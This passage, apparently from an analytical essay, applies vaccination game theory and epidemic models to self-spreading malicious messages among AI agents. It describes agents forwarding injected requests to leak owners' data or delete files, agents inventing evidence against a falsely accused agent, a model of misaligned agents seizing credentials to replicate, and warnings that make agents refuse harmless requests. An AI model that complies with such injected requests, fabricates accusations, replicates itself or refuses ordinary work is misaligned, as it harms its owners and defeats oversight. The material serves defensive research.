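The threshold is also less sharp in a small population. *The Effects of Imitation Dynamics on Vaccination Behaviours in SIR-Network Model* notes that the rule that an infection dies out when R0 is below 1 and persists when it is above 1 holds strictly only in models without chance and with an infinite population. In the town, R0 is above 1 with 13 filters and below 1 with 14, but the chance that the first compromised agent compromises nobody else rises only from 32% to 38%.

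Fine and colleagues advise managers of vaccination programmes to be wary of target thresholds and, in most circumstances, to aim to vaccinate everyone, knowing that they will fall short. They write that models are "just tautologies of their assumptions", and the assumptions have to come from field data.

### The vaccination game

The threshold is the vaccination coverage a population needs. In *Vaccination and the theory of games*, Bauch and Earn (2004) ask how much coverage results when people decide for themselves whether to vaccinate.

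Let *r* be the perceived burden of vaccination as a fraction of the perceived burden of infection. If an unvaccinated person has a chance *π* of catching the disease, a self-interested person vaccinates when *π* is greater than *r*. But *π* depends on what everyone else does.

Tjikundi and Broom (2025), in *The Vaccination Game on Networks*, set out the model's equations. The disease is always present, newborns replace people who die, recovery brings lifelong immunity and the vaccine works perfectly. The formula for *π* follows from a short argument. As long as the disease persists at a steady level, each case causes exactly one more on average, so a share 1/R0 of the population must be susceptible at any time. These people are all among the unvaccinated, who make up a share 1 − *v*. So a fraction 1/(R0·(1 − *v*)) of the unvaccinated have escaped infection so far, and in this model that is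 also each one's chance of escaping for life. The chance of infection is therefore

*π* = 1 − 1/(R0·(1 − *v*))

With an R0 of 3, an unvaccinated person's lifetime risk of infection is 67% if nobody vaccinates, 33% if half the population does, and zero once coverage reaches 67%.

People go on vaccinating until *π* has fallen to *r*. Setting the two equal gives the voluntary coverage:

*v* = 1 − 1/(R0·(1 − *r*))

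If R0 is 3 and *r* is 0.2, coverage settles at 58%. An unvaccinated person then has a 20% chance of suffering the full loss from infection, while a vaccinated person bears 20% of that loss for certain, so neither would gain by choosing differently. For a firm in the town, this is roughly like buying a $200 filter to prevent a $1,000 loss.

Voluntary coverage can't reach the threshold unless vaccination has no drawbacks. At 67% coverage the disease disappears, so the last person to get vaccinated gains nothing from it and does better to skip it. The same is true of the person before her, and so on, until enough disease remains to make vaccination worthwhile. Bauch, Galvani and Earn (2003), in *Group interest versus self-interest in smallpox vaccination policy*, had described the same conflict between individual and group interest in plans for voluntary mass vaccination in the United States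 against a smallpox attack by terrorists.

| Cost of vaccination relative to infection (*r*) | Voluntary coverage when R0 = 3 | Shortfall from the 67% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 66.6% | 0.03 points |
| 0.05 | 65% | 2 points |
| 0.2 | 58% | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 33% | 33 points |
| 0.67 or more | 0% | 67 points |

Closing the eight-point gap in coverage would reduce the average person's burden from vaccination and infection by a third. At 58% coverage, that burden equals 0.2 of an infection. At 67%, it would be 0.13, because vaccinated people would still bear 0.2 and everyone else would bear nothing. Below the threshold, each extra vaccination in this model prevents one infection somewhere in the population, but at 58% coverage the person who vaccinates gets a fifth of that benefit and other people get the rest. When *r* is between 0.67 and 1, nobody vaccinates voluntarily, although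 each vaccination would still prevent an infection that is more burdensome than the vaccination.

This is a game of strategic substitutes, like the one with Safeguard B, and the table shows that the harm from free riding depends mostly on *r*. *Ebola could be eradicated through voluntary vaccination* applies the same reasoning to an extreme case, a disease that kills about half of those who catch it. There *r* is so small that self-interest alone brings coverage almost to the threshold. A $20 filter against a $1,000 loss would be closer to the Ebola case than to the measles debates, since *r* would be 0.02 and the shortfall less than one point.

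People decide based on the costs they perceive, though. If the joiner thinks a compromised agent would cost him $50 when it would really cost $1,000, he treats the $20 filter as if *r* were 0.4. If every firm made the same mistake, coverage would settle at 44%. Most of that shortfall would come from the mistake, so telling firms what a compromise costs would do more good than appealing to their civic duty.

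Perceptions can also change suddenly. Bauch and Earn find that a rise in the perceived risk of a vaccine tends to cause a larger drop in uptake for diseases that spread more easily, and that coverage is hard to restore after a scare even if the perceived risk falls a long way. The formula gives the first result if the scare is severe. Suppose *r* starts at 0.1, so that voluntary coverage is 93% with an R0 of 15 and 63% with an R0 of 3. A scare that persuades everyone the vaccine is as bad as the disease reduces coverage to zero in both cases, which is a larger drop for the more contagious disease. A mild scare reduces coverage more for the less contagious disease. If *r* rises from 0.1 to 0.2, coverage falls by about five points with an R0 of 3 and one point with an R0 of 15.

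Some evidence fits these models of how people decide whether to vaccinate. Fine and colleagues point to several countries where measles and whooping cough had become rare and vaccination coverage fell after media scares. *Rapid Emergence of Free-Riding Behavior in New Pediatric Immunization Programs* describes how success could undermine voluntary programmes, because the risk of infection falls as coverage rises while the perceived risk of the vaccine stays the same. About half of Americans skip the yearly flu shot, and *Open-minded imitation can achieve near-optimal vaccination coverage* (2018) cites earlier work that found this pattern consistent with a vaccination game.

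When half a population skips a vaccine, the cause may be free riding, but it may also be forgetfulness, distrust or limited clinic hours. *Free Riding in Healthcare Through a Game-Theoretic Lens*, a review, finds support for free-riding motives as well as effects of trust, social norms, mandates and misinformation. It also argues that no single game describes all vaccination decisions and that some resemble coordination problems. Laboratory experiments can separate these motives better than national uptake figures can.

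### Uneven networks and imitation

Tjikundi and Broom replaced random mixing with seven real networks, which included face-to-face contacts in a Malawian village, at a conference and in a primary school on two days, as well as three Facebook networks. Coverage fell in all of them as *r* rose, but the shape of the decline depended on how unevenly people were connected.

In the more uneven networks, people vaccinated more than in an evenly mixed population when vaccination was cheap and less when it was expensive. The switch came at an *r* of about 0.39 in the village, which had 86 people with an average of about eight contacts each, and at about 0.3 in one of the Facebook networks. This is probably because a few very well-connected people keep an infection going at levels of coverage that would otherwise end it, so there is still a reason to vaccinate. But most people in such a network have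 few contacts and run little risk, which lowers the average risk, so vaccination stops being worthwhile at a lower cost.

In Tjikundi and Broom's model, everyone responds to the average risk in the population, whatever their own position in the network. This may be reasonable for parents who know only that measles is going around. But the wholesaler can see that his agent handles ten times as much mail as the joiner's. If he buys a filter out of self-interest for that reason, the busiest part of the network will be protected first, which is where protection does most to slow the spread. Tjikundi and Broom leave this possibility for later work.

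People also copy each other's vaccination decisions. In the simulations of *The Impact of Imitation on Vaccination Behavior in Social Contact Networks*, some individuals calculated their own best choice and others imitated a contact. When vaccination was expensive, imitation could reduce coverage. When it was cheap, imitation increased coverage but also made epidemics larger, because people who refused the vaccine ended up clustered together and stayed exposed. An analyst who ignored this clustering could badly underestimate the coverage needed for herd immunity.

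Imitation can also make coverage unstable. Bauch's *Dynamic games with imitation predict vaccinating behaviour* finds that uptake is more likely to swing up and down where people imitate readily. An outbreak makes vaccination popular, the disease becomes rarer, many people stop vaccinating at once, and the disease returns. Email filters could follow the same cycle if firms buy them after a well-publicised incident and let the subscriptions lapse in a quiet year. Other kinds of imitation do better, including the open-minded imitation in the 2018 paper's title, which can bring coverage close to the best level.

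### Models of spread among AI agents

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, wrote down an early epidemic model for AI agents. In each round the agents pair off at random, and one member of each pair questions the other. A compromised questioner compromises its partner with probability *β*, and nothing passes in the other direction. Each compromised agent recovers with probability *γ* per round. If *c* is the share of agents that are compromised, then

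d*c*/d*t* = *β*·*c*·(1 − *c*)/2 − *γ*·*c*

The first term counts new compromises, with a factor of one half because only half the agents ask questions in any round. The second term counts recoveries.

If *β* ≤ 2*γ*, the spread dies out. Otherwise the compromised share settles at 1 − 2*γ*/*β*, whether one agent or many were compromised at first. If *β* is 0.6 and *γ* is 0.1, a compromised agent stays compromised for ten rounds on average, asks questions in five of them, and each time has a 60% chance of compromising a clean partner. R0 is therefore 3, and two thirds of the agents end up compromised. By the same calculation as for a disease, a perfect filter in more than two thirds of the agents would prevent this.

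Recovery matters as much as transmission in this model. If operators doubled the recovery rate *γ* to 0.2, R0 would fall to 1.5 and the coverage needed would fall from 67% to 33%. In Gu and colleagues' set-up, an agent recovered when newer images pushed the harmful one out of its limited memory, so agents with longer memories recovered more slowly. Clearing an email agent's working memory every night might similarly help it recover, but it would also make the agent forget more of its owner's business. Recovery gives no immunity in this model, so the bookkeeper's agent can fall for the same message again.

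The time available to respond barely grows with the size of the population. Gu and colleagues calculate that, if every exposure succeeds and no agent recovers, compromising a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than compromising a million. They leave open how to build a practical defence that keeps *β* below 2*γ*. The model treats both rates as constants, and their values for real products have to be measured by experiment.

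A more recent model adds vaccination. In *Agent-Native Immune System* by Shen, Chang and colleagues (2026), agents are susceptible, infected, recovered or vaccinated, and a "vaccine" can be anything from a rule in the prompt to a small adjustment of the model's parameters. The number of infected agents, *I*, changes according to

d*I*/d*t* = *β*·*S*·*I* − *σ*·*I*

where *S* is the susceptible share and *σ* the recovery rate. Shen and colleagues don't derive a threshold, but one follows directly. Infections grow only while *S* is greater than *σ*/*β*, which is 1/R0 again. Vaccinated agents can't catch anything in these equations, so the model leaves out the problem of imperfect efficacy.

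The one new idea in the paper by Shen and colleagues is that vaccinated agents pass their protection on to susceptible ones, so a fix can spread through the network much as an attack does. If that worked, the joinery's agent could pick up protection from the bookkeeper's agent without the joiner deciding anything, and free riding would no longer be a problem. It would also give attackers another route, since agents that accept fixes from their neighbours might accept fake ones. Shen and colleagues acknowledge this danger and propose that agents verify where a vaccine came from before loading it.

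The equations can't yet support predictions. New vaccinated agents appear without leaving the susceptible group, and agents whose protection wears off vanish instead of becoming susceptible again, so the total number of agents changes for no reason. Shen and colleagues define one symbol as the vaccine's efficacy, but the equations use it as the speed at which the vaccine spreads. They didn't measure any of the parameters or give values for them, and they say the framework still needs to be tested against realistic attacks.

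### When compromised agents work together

In the models above, each compromised agent acts alone. At the start of an outbreak, each case causes the same average number of new cases whether there are two cases or twenty, so a single case can start an epidemic if R0 is above 1. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, show that this changes if the agents collaborate.

The model describes a population of misaligned agents, which pursue goals their operators didn't intend. They get hold of computers or account credentials and use them to run more agents. In each period, the *N* agents make a joint attempt that succeeds with probability *p*(*N*). Success adds *κ* new agents for each existing one. In the same period, a share *μ* of the agents disappears because somebody shuts them down or their stolen credentials expire. The population grows if *κ*·*p*(*N*) is greater than *μ*, so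 the break-even success rate is *μ*/*κ*.

If the agents work separately, their success rate doesn't depend on how many there are. Either a population of any size grows or a population of any size shrinks. If they share discoveries and divide up the work, larger groups succeed more often. Crawley and Tanaka model this as

*p*(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *p*₀)·(*N*/*N*₀)^(−*g*)

where *p*₀ is the success rate at a tested size *N*₀ and *g* is the "collaboration gain". Each doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−*g*). Setting *p*(*N*) equal to the break-even rate *b* gives a critical size:

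*N*crit = *N*₀·[(1 − *p*₀)/(1 − *b*)]^(1/*g*)

Populations below a critical size shrink, while larger ones grow. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who with a colleague found in 1932 that goldfish survive longer in a group than alone.

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, the break-even rate is 20% and the collaboration gain is 0.035. A group of 16 therefore dies out. Each doubling of the group reduces the chance of failure by only 2.4%, but these reductions accumulate, and the success rate rises to 12% with 32 agents, 18% with 256 and just over 20% with 512. The critical size is about 463 agents. A laboratory that tested 16 of these agents and saw them die out could deploy 500 of the same model and see them multiply.

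Stronger outside defences raise the break-even rate. If each success adds one agent for every existing one, the rate rises from 20% to 25% when defenders shut down a quarter of the agents in each period instead of a fifth. It also rises to 25% if locked-down computers and better-protected passwords cut the gain from each success by a fifth. At a break-even rate of 25%, the critical size is 16 × (0.90/0.75)^(1/0.035), or about 2,900.

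| Break-even success rate | Critical population size |
|---|---|
| 15% | 82 |
| 20% | 463 |
| 25% | about 2,900 |
| 30% | about 21,000 |

In this model, modest improvements in ordinary computer security provide a lot of protection. They are also a total-effort public good. Even if the dental practice runs no AI agent, it contributes by protecting its passwords and updating its computers. Its share of the benefit is far too small to influence its decision, but it has good reasons to take these steps anyway, since ordinary thieves also want its passwords.

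The critical size also makes early action valuable. In the 20% case, defenders who reduce a population from 500 to 400 can expect the rest to dwindle under the usual rate of removal. If they wait until it has reached 5,000, they must remove more than 90% of it to get the same result.

Crawley and Tanaka call this a toy theory, and nobody has measured a critical size for any real population of agents. The result is extremely sensitive to the collaboration gain. They estimated the gain from OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069 depending on how much reasoning the agents did. Across those values, with the rest of the example unchanged, the critical size ranges from about 88 to about 1,800. Each fit uses only three data points, and writing an exploit is only part of what agents would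 need to do to set up copies of themselves.

The critical size also depends on how collaboration scales. If extra agents duplicate some of each other's work, the critical size in the example rises to about 1,700. If a shared bottleneck limits what the group can do, there may be no critical size, in which case every population shrinks. If crowding makes very large groups less effective than medium-sized ones, the population grows only when it has between about 760 and 2,600 agents.

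There is little evidence to settle this. OpenAI's published results on cybersecurity tasks cover groups of up to 16 agents, though it has run about 10,000 at once on a mathematics problem. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to test larger groups in controlled settings before deploying them, and to increase the numbers gradually. Such tests would also need to measure how quickly defenders notice. In the model, each agent is as likely to be shut down in a group of 5,000 as in a group of 16, but 5,000 agents breaking into computers would probably attract more attention. If the chance of being shut down rises fast enough with group size, the population may never become large enough to sustain itself.

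## Experiments on spread and protection among AI agents

Epidemic models need two numbers that only experiments can supply: how often a compromised agent compromises the agents it talks to, and how much of this a safeguard prevents. Simulations offer rough estimates of both. To test herd immunity directly, researchers would also have to vary the share of agents that have a safeguard and measure the harm to those that don't. None of the experiments below does this cleanly, although one in which a "cure" spreads between agents comes close.

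### How far a message travels

Papadopoulos and colleagues used two set-ups. In one, six agents worked on a shared software project for 30 turns each. Five were ordinary coding agents with tasks, files and a private memory file. The sixth had instructions to hold an idea and spread it, and at first it could only send messages. The ideas were whale conservation, the welfare of AI systems, the dominance of one country and the dominance of AI over humans. A language model proposed versions of the instructions, the team tested how well each one spread the idea, and the model revised the best, usually for nine generations.

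At the end, another language model read each agent's memory file and scored it from 0 to 3. Only a 3, for notes that clearly advocated the idea, counted as success. This strict test can miss cases. DeepSeek V3.2 hardly registered the AI welfare idea because it failed to write to its memory, a failure the team attributed mainly to the model's limited ability.

The spread of ideas depended heavily on which agents could message each other. In one version of the network, the sixth agent could message all the others, and its ideas often took hold. In the other, it could message only one agent, which could message the remaining four. Ideas spread much less in this second version because they usually failed to pass from that agent to the other four, although they did in some trials. The team had bred these messages in the first network, where a message could score well without being contagious,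 that is, without any recipient passing it on.

The other set-up tests longer chains. An agent meets a newcomer, and each takes ten turns. The software then deletes their conversation and keeps only their files, including a file of standing instructions that each agent can edit, as in OpenClaw. If the newcomer's files now contain the message and directions to pass it on, the newcomer then meets another new agent.

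Messages bred for this setting spread much more easily. Some of the ideas lasted for ten meetings. Four other messages each contained a request for an action, ranging from leaving an advertisement in a text file to deleting a user's files, and all four kept spreading.

| Who carried the request | Meetings in which the newcomer took it up | Failures due to the carrier | Failures due to the newcomer |
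|---|---|---|---|
| The original agent | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| A later agent with the message in its standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| A later agent with the message in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

Most later carriers (88%) had the message in their standing instructions, so on average they passed it on in about half their meetings. Papadopoulos and colleagues note that a message tends to spread exponentially if each carrier meets more than 1/*p* agents, where *p* is the chance of success per meeting. This is the same as R0 being greater than 1. With *p* at one half, three meetings are enough. If each agent in the town met 20 others, R0 would be 10, and a perfect safeguard would have to cover 90% of agents to produce herd immunity.

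The calculation shows how quickly the coverage needed could rise if trusted agents converse freely. It isn't an estimate for email, because the agents in the chain had little else to do and each had a partner ready to talk for ten turns. They could also rewrite their own standing instructions, which not every product allows.

Agents with a longer history can be just as compliant. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) reports tests on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents, each acting for a person. The testers sent one agent a message that asked for its owner's private data and told it to forward the request. All six agents in the test group complied. If each step had a 50% chance of success, six successes in a row would happen less than 2% of the time. Either these agents were easier to compromise than those in the chain, or Microsoft chose a striking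 case to report.

The message kept circulating for over twelve minutes and used more than 100 calls to language models, billed to the agents' owners. It stopped only when the agents reached their action limits. This supports the idea that a cap on activity can end an outbreak, but this cap was far too high to prevent the harm, since every agent had already given away its data.

Public posts were a poor route for spreading messages. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a small copy of Moltbook, a social network for agents, and couldn't breed any message that survived a second step from agent to agent. Agents treated the posts as untrusted, had many other posts to read, and diluted the message when they wrote their own. The one partial success relied on an ordinary malicious script that overwrote the next agent's instructions. It spread from one agent to the next in about 60% of attempts with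 Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4. In posts from the real Moltbook, the team found several attempts to spread messages but no convincing case of one spreading from agent to agent.

Email probably falls between the two settings. A message from a stranger resembles a public post, while one from a regular correspondent is closer to the direct conversations in the chain. If so, a filter like Safeguard A, which does not scan mail from known senders, protects least where spread is most likely.

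### What makes an agent susceptible

The choice of model made a large difference, but a model could resist in one setting and give in in the other.

| Model | AI dominance idea in the coding project | Requests for an action in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Immune | Immune |
| GPT-5.4 | Immune | About as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Immune | Susceptible |
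| Gemini 3 Flash | Susceptible | Susceptible |

In the chain, Sonnet refused to act as the first carrier. It deleted the message from its own instructions and warned its partner. A firm running Sonnet and the firm's correspondents would have had this protection without installing anything. This is the expected result if the developer can supply the best shot. But GPT-5.4's results show that an operator can't assume every capable model will do the same.

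Harmful ideas generally spread less than benign ones. Whale conservation and AI welfare spread across the models tested, except where DeepSeek's memory problem interfered. An attempt to breed a message that would make agents leak secrets failed completely with Haiku and had some success with Gemini 3 Flash. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a message that does a lot of damage and one that spreads widely, at least with well-defended models. Even when the AI dominance idea took over a group of Gemini agents, they seldom did anything seriously harmful. They sent commands to the surrounding network in only one of 20 trials, though they more often wrote files meant to preserve the idea.

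Spread also depended on the agents' instructions and tasks. Agents with empty standing instructions were the most susceptible. Coding tasks reduced spread, mainly because agents carrying the message continued their unfinished work and didn't mention it. Having work to do should also help an email agent, but perhaps less, because its work consists of reading and sending messages. Giving agents distinct personalities did not protect them against requests to take an action.

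The messages changed as they spread. Agents reworded the ideas, and most became milder. For example, an idea about American dominance became a concern for the agents' own computer infrastructure. Messages with instructions to copy them exactly lasted better, though in runs of 20 steps, some altered versions of these eventually spread better than the originals. The test was small and artificial, but it suggests that a filter could become less effective even if no attacker rewords the message.

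### The price of protecting one agent

Papadopoulos and colleagues tested a safeguard that is very easy to add, a short paragraph in an agent's standing instructions. The paragraph warned that some agents carry self-spreading ideas, and told the agent not to comply with any request to do something and pass the request on. It stopped the spread of all four requests for an action.

The team then tried to breed messages that would defeat the warning. After 15 generations and more than 150 messages, none had spread beyond the first agent it reached, and the great majority failed even there. The team usually gives each message three parallel tries at the first step. Occasionally the first agent carried out the action but refused to pass the request on. In those cases the warning protected everyone except the agent's owner, much like the proposed malaria vaccines that only stop onward transmission.

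The evidence for this near-total immunity is narrow, despite the many attempts. The effort to defeat the warning used only Claude Haiku 4.5. The breeding method also favours messages that openly ask to be passed on, which is what the warning describes. One version with subtler wording got through the first step about 5% of the time. Papadopoulos and colleagues don't rule out that a more sophisticated message could persuade a model to ignore its standing instructions, though they expect small changes to the warning to defeat most such messages.

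A warning can also make an agent refuse harmless requests. For example, an email agent warned against acting on messages and forwarding them may refuse to send a delivery note to the driver. Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured both protection and this kind of refusal in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction that would lead to the laboratory's destruction. In a separate test, they gave agents odd but harmless requests and counted how many the agents accepted.

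The researchers compared two kinds of safeguard. One was a general instruction to beware of malicious messages. The other, which they call a vaccine, was a false memory of having received a malicious request and handled it safely. One version of each safeguard encouraged the agent only to refuse, and another encouraged it to alert other agents as well.

| Safeguard, given to every agent | Runs in which the laboratory survived | Odd but harmless requests accepted |
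|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% |
| Instruction to refuse | 87.2% | 52.3% |
| Instruction to refuse and alert others | 87.8% | 60.7% |
| False memory of refusing | 83.3% | 87.5% |
| False memory of refusing and alerting others | 90.0% | 87.6% |

The survival figures average over five OpenAI models, with 36 runs for each model and safeguard. On average, only the instructions reduced cooperation, although the title suggests that security always reduces it. The best false memory cut the rate of disasters from 23.3% to 10% with no measurable loss of cooperation. The plain instruction cut it to 12.8%, but agents refused about 40% of the unusual requests they would otherwise have accepted.

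A cost like that could easily stop a firm from adopting a safeguard. Suppose the joinery gets ten unusual but genuine requests a month, and sorting out each wrongly refused one takes $20 of the joiner's time. Accepting 52% of them instead of 87% would cost him about $840 a year. He would have turned down the $700 filter in the first example, so he would turn down this safeguard too, even if the software were free. A false memory that costs him nothing would reduce both *r*, the relative cost of protection, and the shortfall from free riding to almost zero.

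The averages combine very different results from individual models. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, the plain instruction protected the laboratory in every run, but acceptance of odd requests fell from 91.7% to 26.1%. The false memory of refusing also protected the laboratory in every run and left acceptance unchanged. For GPT-4o mini, the laboratory survived only half the time, with or without the false memory. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, both instructions lowered the survival rate.

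Each of these survival figures comes from only 36 runs, so some of the differences are probably due to chance. Still, a bookkeeper couldn't guess which safeguard suits her model, and she is unlikely to run the tests herself. A developer could run them once for all its customers.

All five models are now old, and Peigné and colleagues used simple attacks and defences. They also acknowledge that accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together. Even so, it seems generally true that a test recording only blocked attacks can make an agent that refuses everything look excellent.

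### Protection that reaches other agents

Some safeguards could help agents that don't have them. In the laboratory, an agent that alerts its colleagues provides a public good in the ordinary sense. Adding alerts raised the survival rate from 83.3% to 90.0% with false memories, but only from 87.2% to 87.8% with instructions. The larger difference is a little under two standard errors, so it might be due to chance. Every agent had the same safeguard, so the results don't show whether alerts protect agents without one.

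In many meetings in the chain experiment, warned agents refused the message and also persuaded the carrier to remove it from its own instructions. In terms of Gu and colleagues' model, refusing lowers the transmission rate *β*, and persuading the carrier raises the recovery rate *γ*. If email agents behaved like this, the bookkeeper's warning would protect firms that receive mail from her and could also cure firms that send mail to her.

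*Cowpox* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a strategy that relied entirely on cures. It used Gu and colleagues' set-up, in which a doctored image passes between agents that chat in pairs. The defender controlled only a few of the 128 agents. When one of these defending agents detected that an image had produced a malicious reply, it made a harmless image that the agents' search software would rank slightly above the harmful one. Ordinary agents then chose the harmless image and passed it on. The defending agents' detector misjudged about 15% of test cases on a single check, but this mattered little because a defending agent usually encountered the harmful image several times.

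Without any defence, at least 99% of the agents behaved maliciously at the peak. With four defending agents, the peak was between 55% and 78%, depending on the attack. By round 50, no more than about 3% were still compromised, compared with over 90% in the undefended system. Even with the defence, around nine in ten agents were compromised at some point, because a defending agent can't make a cure until it has encountered the harmful image, and by then the image has reached many others.

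Wu and colleagues also varied the number of defending agents, up to 16 of the 128, or one in eight. With 16, the peak share of agents compromised at once fell to nearly 40%. This figure doesn't separate out the 112 agents that the defender didn't control. But even if every compromised agent was among those 112, only about 46% of the 112 were compromised at once, instead of all of them, so agents whose owners did nothing clearly benefited.

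The ordinary agents, however, received the protection themselves and kept it until the harmless image dropped out of their memory, so the benefit didn't come from herd immunity. The protection resembles the spreading vaccine that Shen and colleagues modelled. If one firm's defending agent can cure the whole town, other firms have little reason to run their own, which makes protection a best-shot problem.

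The method depends on a weakness in the ordinary agents, which spread both the cure and the attack by picking up and sharing whatever image their search software ranks highest. An email agent trained to ignore instructions from other agents would probably also ignore a cure sent as an instruction.

Wu and colleagues tested an attacker who used a captured cure to build a new harmful image. The new image caused a second outbreak, with a much lower peak than the first. But they ran all their tests in one artificial environment where every agent used the same model, and they expect the cure would need changes for systems that work differently.

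Protective behavior may also spread among agents. On Microsoft Research's platform, a few agents began to act as if they were in charge of security. One kept posting warnings about suspicious content, although its instructions were only to protect its owner's data. Another wrote a privacy manifesto that became a top post, and other agents later echoed the manifesto's language when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft's researchers conclude that a few agents set a norm that made the network more resistant to attacks.

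That may be right, but they give no success rates from before and after the manifesto, and they had no similar network without a manifesto to compare it with. The agents also kept records of past conversations, so some might have recognised the attacks anyway.

A false warning also spread widely. The testers got one agent to post that another was behaving suspiciously, then nudged a few more to support the claim. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some of those agents invented evidence. One agent called the response a witch hunt and got more downvotes than upvotes. Shared warnings are valuable only if agents can tell true warnings from false ones, which these agents often couldn't do.

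### When agents follow the majority

A group of agents can also change its behavior without receiving any instruction to spread something. In De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues' *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026), each agent in a population chooses between two opinions. At every step, one randomly selected agent sees what all the others currently support and chooses again, with no memory of earlier steps. The experiments covered nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions.

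Let *m* be the share of agents that support opinion A minus the share that support B. The chance that an agent chooses A is then close to

*P*(*m*) = ½·{tanh[*β*·(*m* + *h*)] + 1}

Here tanh is a smooth S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, *β* is the strength of conformity (in the earlier models it was a transmission rate), and *h* is the agents' own leaning towards A.

Suppose *β* is 2 and *h* is 0.2. If opinion is evenly split, an agent chooses A 69% of the time. If nine in ten of the others support B, it chooses A only 8% of the time. A large population that starts on the side of B will therefore stay there for a long time, with about 94% supporting B, even though every agent leans towards A. If *h* is above about 0.27, the majority for B does not last and the population shifts to A.

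De Marzo and colleagues call a population misaligned if it settles on the opposite of what it would choose if it started evenly split. Misalignment in this sense is a departure from the group's own tendency and needn't be harmful. They estimate that such a state could persist for about 60% of opinion pairs with Google's Gemini and 30% with ChatGPT.

They also added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion, then removed them. In one test, which used the model Gemma 3 27B and a pair of opinions about gender and biological sex, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of 50 ordinary agents. The ordinary agents kept the new opinion after the stubborn ones left. On renewable versus fossil energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect, because the model's own preference was too strong.

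In this example, tipping the population took 41% of the agents present, though De Marzo and colleagues describe the number needed as small. Assembling that share would be hard in a town of real firms, but easier wherever one person can register many accounts. Microsoft Research's testers set up three fake agents that vouched for one another, and many other agents took this as independent confirmation and handed over private information.

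Conformity can also protect agents, because a stray one tends to come back into line when nearly all the agents around it behave well. De Marzo and colleagues varied the number of stubborn agents on each side and found that a population holds its opinion until the number on the other side passes a threshold, then switches abruptly. A large enough group of stubborn, well-behaved agents could therefore bring the rest back to good behavior. This would make safeguards strategic complements, since each agent is harder to mislead when the others are sound. However, the stubborn agents were all on one side at any given time, so the experiment doesn't show how many defenders it takes to hold off a given number of attackers.

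### How to test for herd immunity

To run the missing experiment, researchers could give the warning to a random share of a group of agents, plant a message with one agent, and count how many unwarned agents the message compromises. They would then repeat this with different shares.

A standard epidemic formula predicts what they should see if herd immunity exists. In a large population where the warning works perfectly and no agent is compromised twice, the share *a* of unwarned agents that a full outbreak compromises satisfies

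*a* = 1 − e^(−R0·(1 − *v*)·*a*)

where *v* is the share with the warning.

| Agents with the warning | Unwarned agents compromised when R0 = 3 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 94% |
| 25% | 85% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 60% | 31% |
| 67% or more | Almost none |

If warnings protect only the agents that have them, the right-hand column would stay at 94% throughout.

The existing designs couldn't have shown this pattern. In the chain, the researchers supply every carrier with fresh partners, so there are always susceptible agents for the message to reach. In the open coding group, the original carrier can write to all five others directly, so warning four of them would do little to protect the fifth. The restricted version is more promising because one agent is the only route to the other four, and warning that agent alone should protect them all. A firm whose agent passes mail between two groups of businesses might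 occupy a similar position in the town.

Papadopoulos and colleagues have published their code, which other researchers could build on. Those researchers would also need to decide how much of the harmful mail comes directly from the attacker. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that spread from agent to agent is useful to an attacker mainly when the attacker cannot reach the targets directly. An attacker who has the addresses of all 21 firms can email each one, and then warnings at 20 firms do not protect the twenty-first.

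## Experiments on who pays for shared protection

The vaccination models predict that people will skip a vaccine once enough others have had it. Laboratory games test this prediction with points that convert into money.

### Vaccination games

*Selfish-rational non-vaccination* (Böhm, Betsch and Korn, 2016) introduced the interactive vaccination game, or I-Vax. Players start with points that represent their health. They lose points if they vaccinate, and may lose more from side effects. Unvaccinated players lose nothing up front but may catch the disease, a risk that falls as more of the others vaccinate. In a one-round version from *Vaccination as a social contract*, players start with 100 points. Those who vaccinate lose 10 points and have a 45% chance of a side effect that takes away another 15, for an average loss of 16.75 points.

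The original experiment involved 180 students in Germany, according to a review of such games by Montagni, Mabchour and Tzourio (2020), *Digital Gamification to Enhance Vaccine Knowledge and Uptake*. The students responded to incentives and made strategic decisions, as the models predict, but those who cared more about other people's results vaccinated more often. Players also gave more weight to losses from the vaccine than to losses from the disease. This is omission bias, the tendency to mind harm from acting more than harm from doing nothing. A bookkeeper with this bias would resent losing a genuine order to her filter more than losing the same amount to a thief, so she might go without a filter even if nobody else had one.

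*Heterogeneous vulnerability and vaccination behavior* (2025) also reports choices in line with the Nash equilibrium, with more vulnerable players vaccinating more often. But some players chose the vaccine regardless of what the others did.

A larger experiment shows how weak free riding can be. In *On the benefits of explaining herd immunity in vaccine advocacy*, Betsch, Böhm and colleagues (2017) described two invented diseases to 2,107 people in seven countries and asked how willing they would be to vaccinate, on a scale from 0 to 100. The vaccine had a 30% chance of side effects that resembled the disease. The researchers told participants that either 42% or 62% of the population was vaccinated and gave them their own risk of infection, calculated with the formula from the vaccination game. Under that formula, a selfish person is indifferent at about 52% coverage if R0 is 3.

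| Disease | Coverage | Risk of infection if unvaccinated | Selfish choice | Average willingness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R0 = 3 | 42% | 43% | Vaccinate | 60 |
| R0 = 3 | 62% | 12% | Don't vaccinate | 55 |
| R0 = 15 | 42% | 89% | Vaccinate | 76 for both levels of coverage together |
| R0 = 15 | 62% | 82% | Vaccinate | (as above) |

For the less contagious disease, everyone in a purely selfish population would be willing to get vaccinated at 42% coverage and no one would be at 62%, but actual willingness fell by less than six points. For the more contagious disease, willingness didn't depend on coverage, as self-interest predicts. The experiment may understate free riding because it measured intentions and participants' pay didn't depend on their answers.

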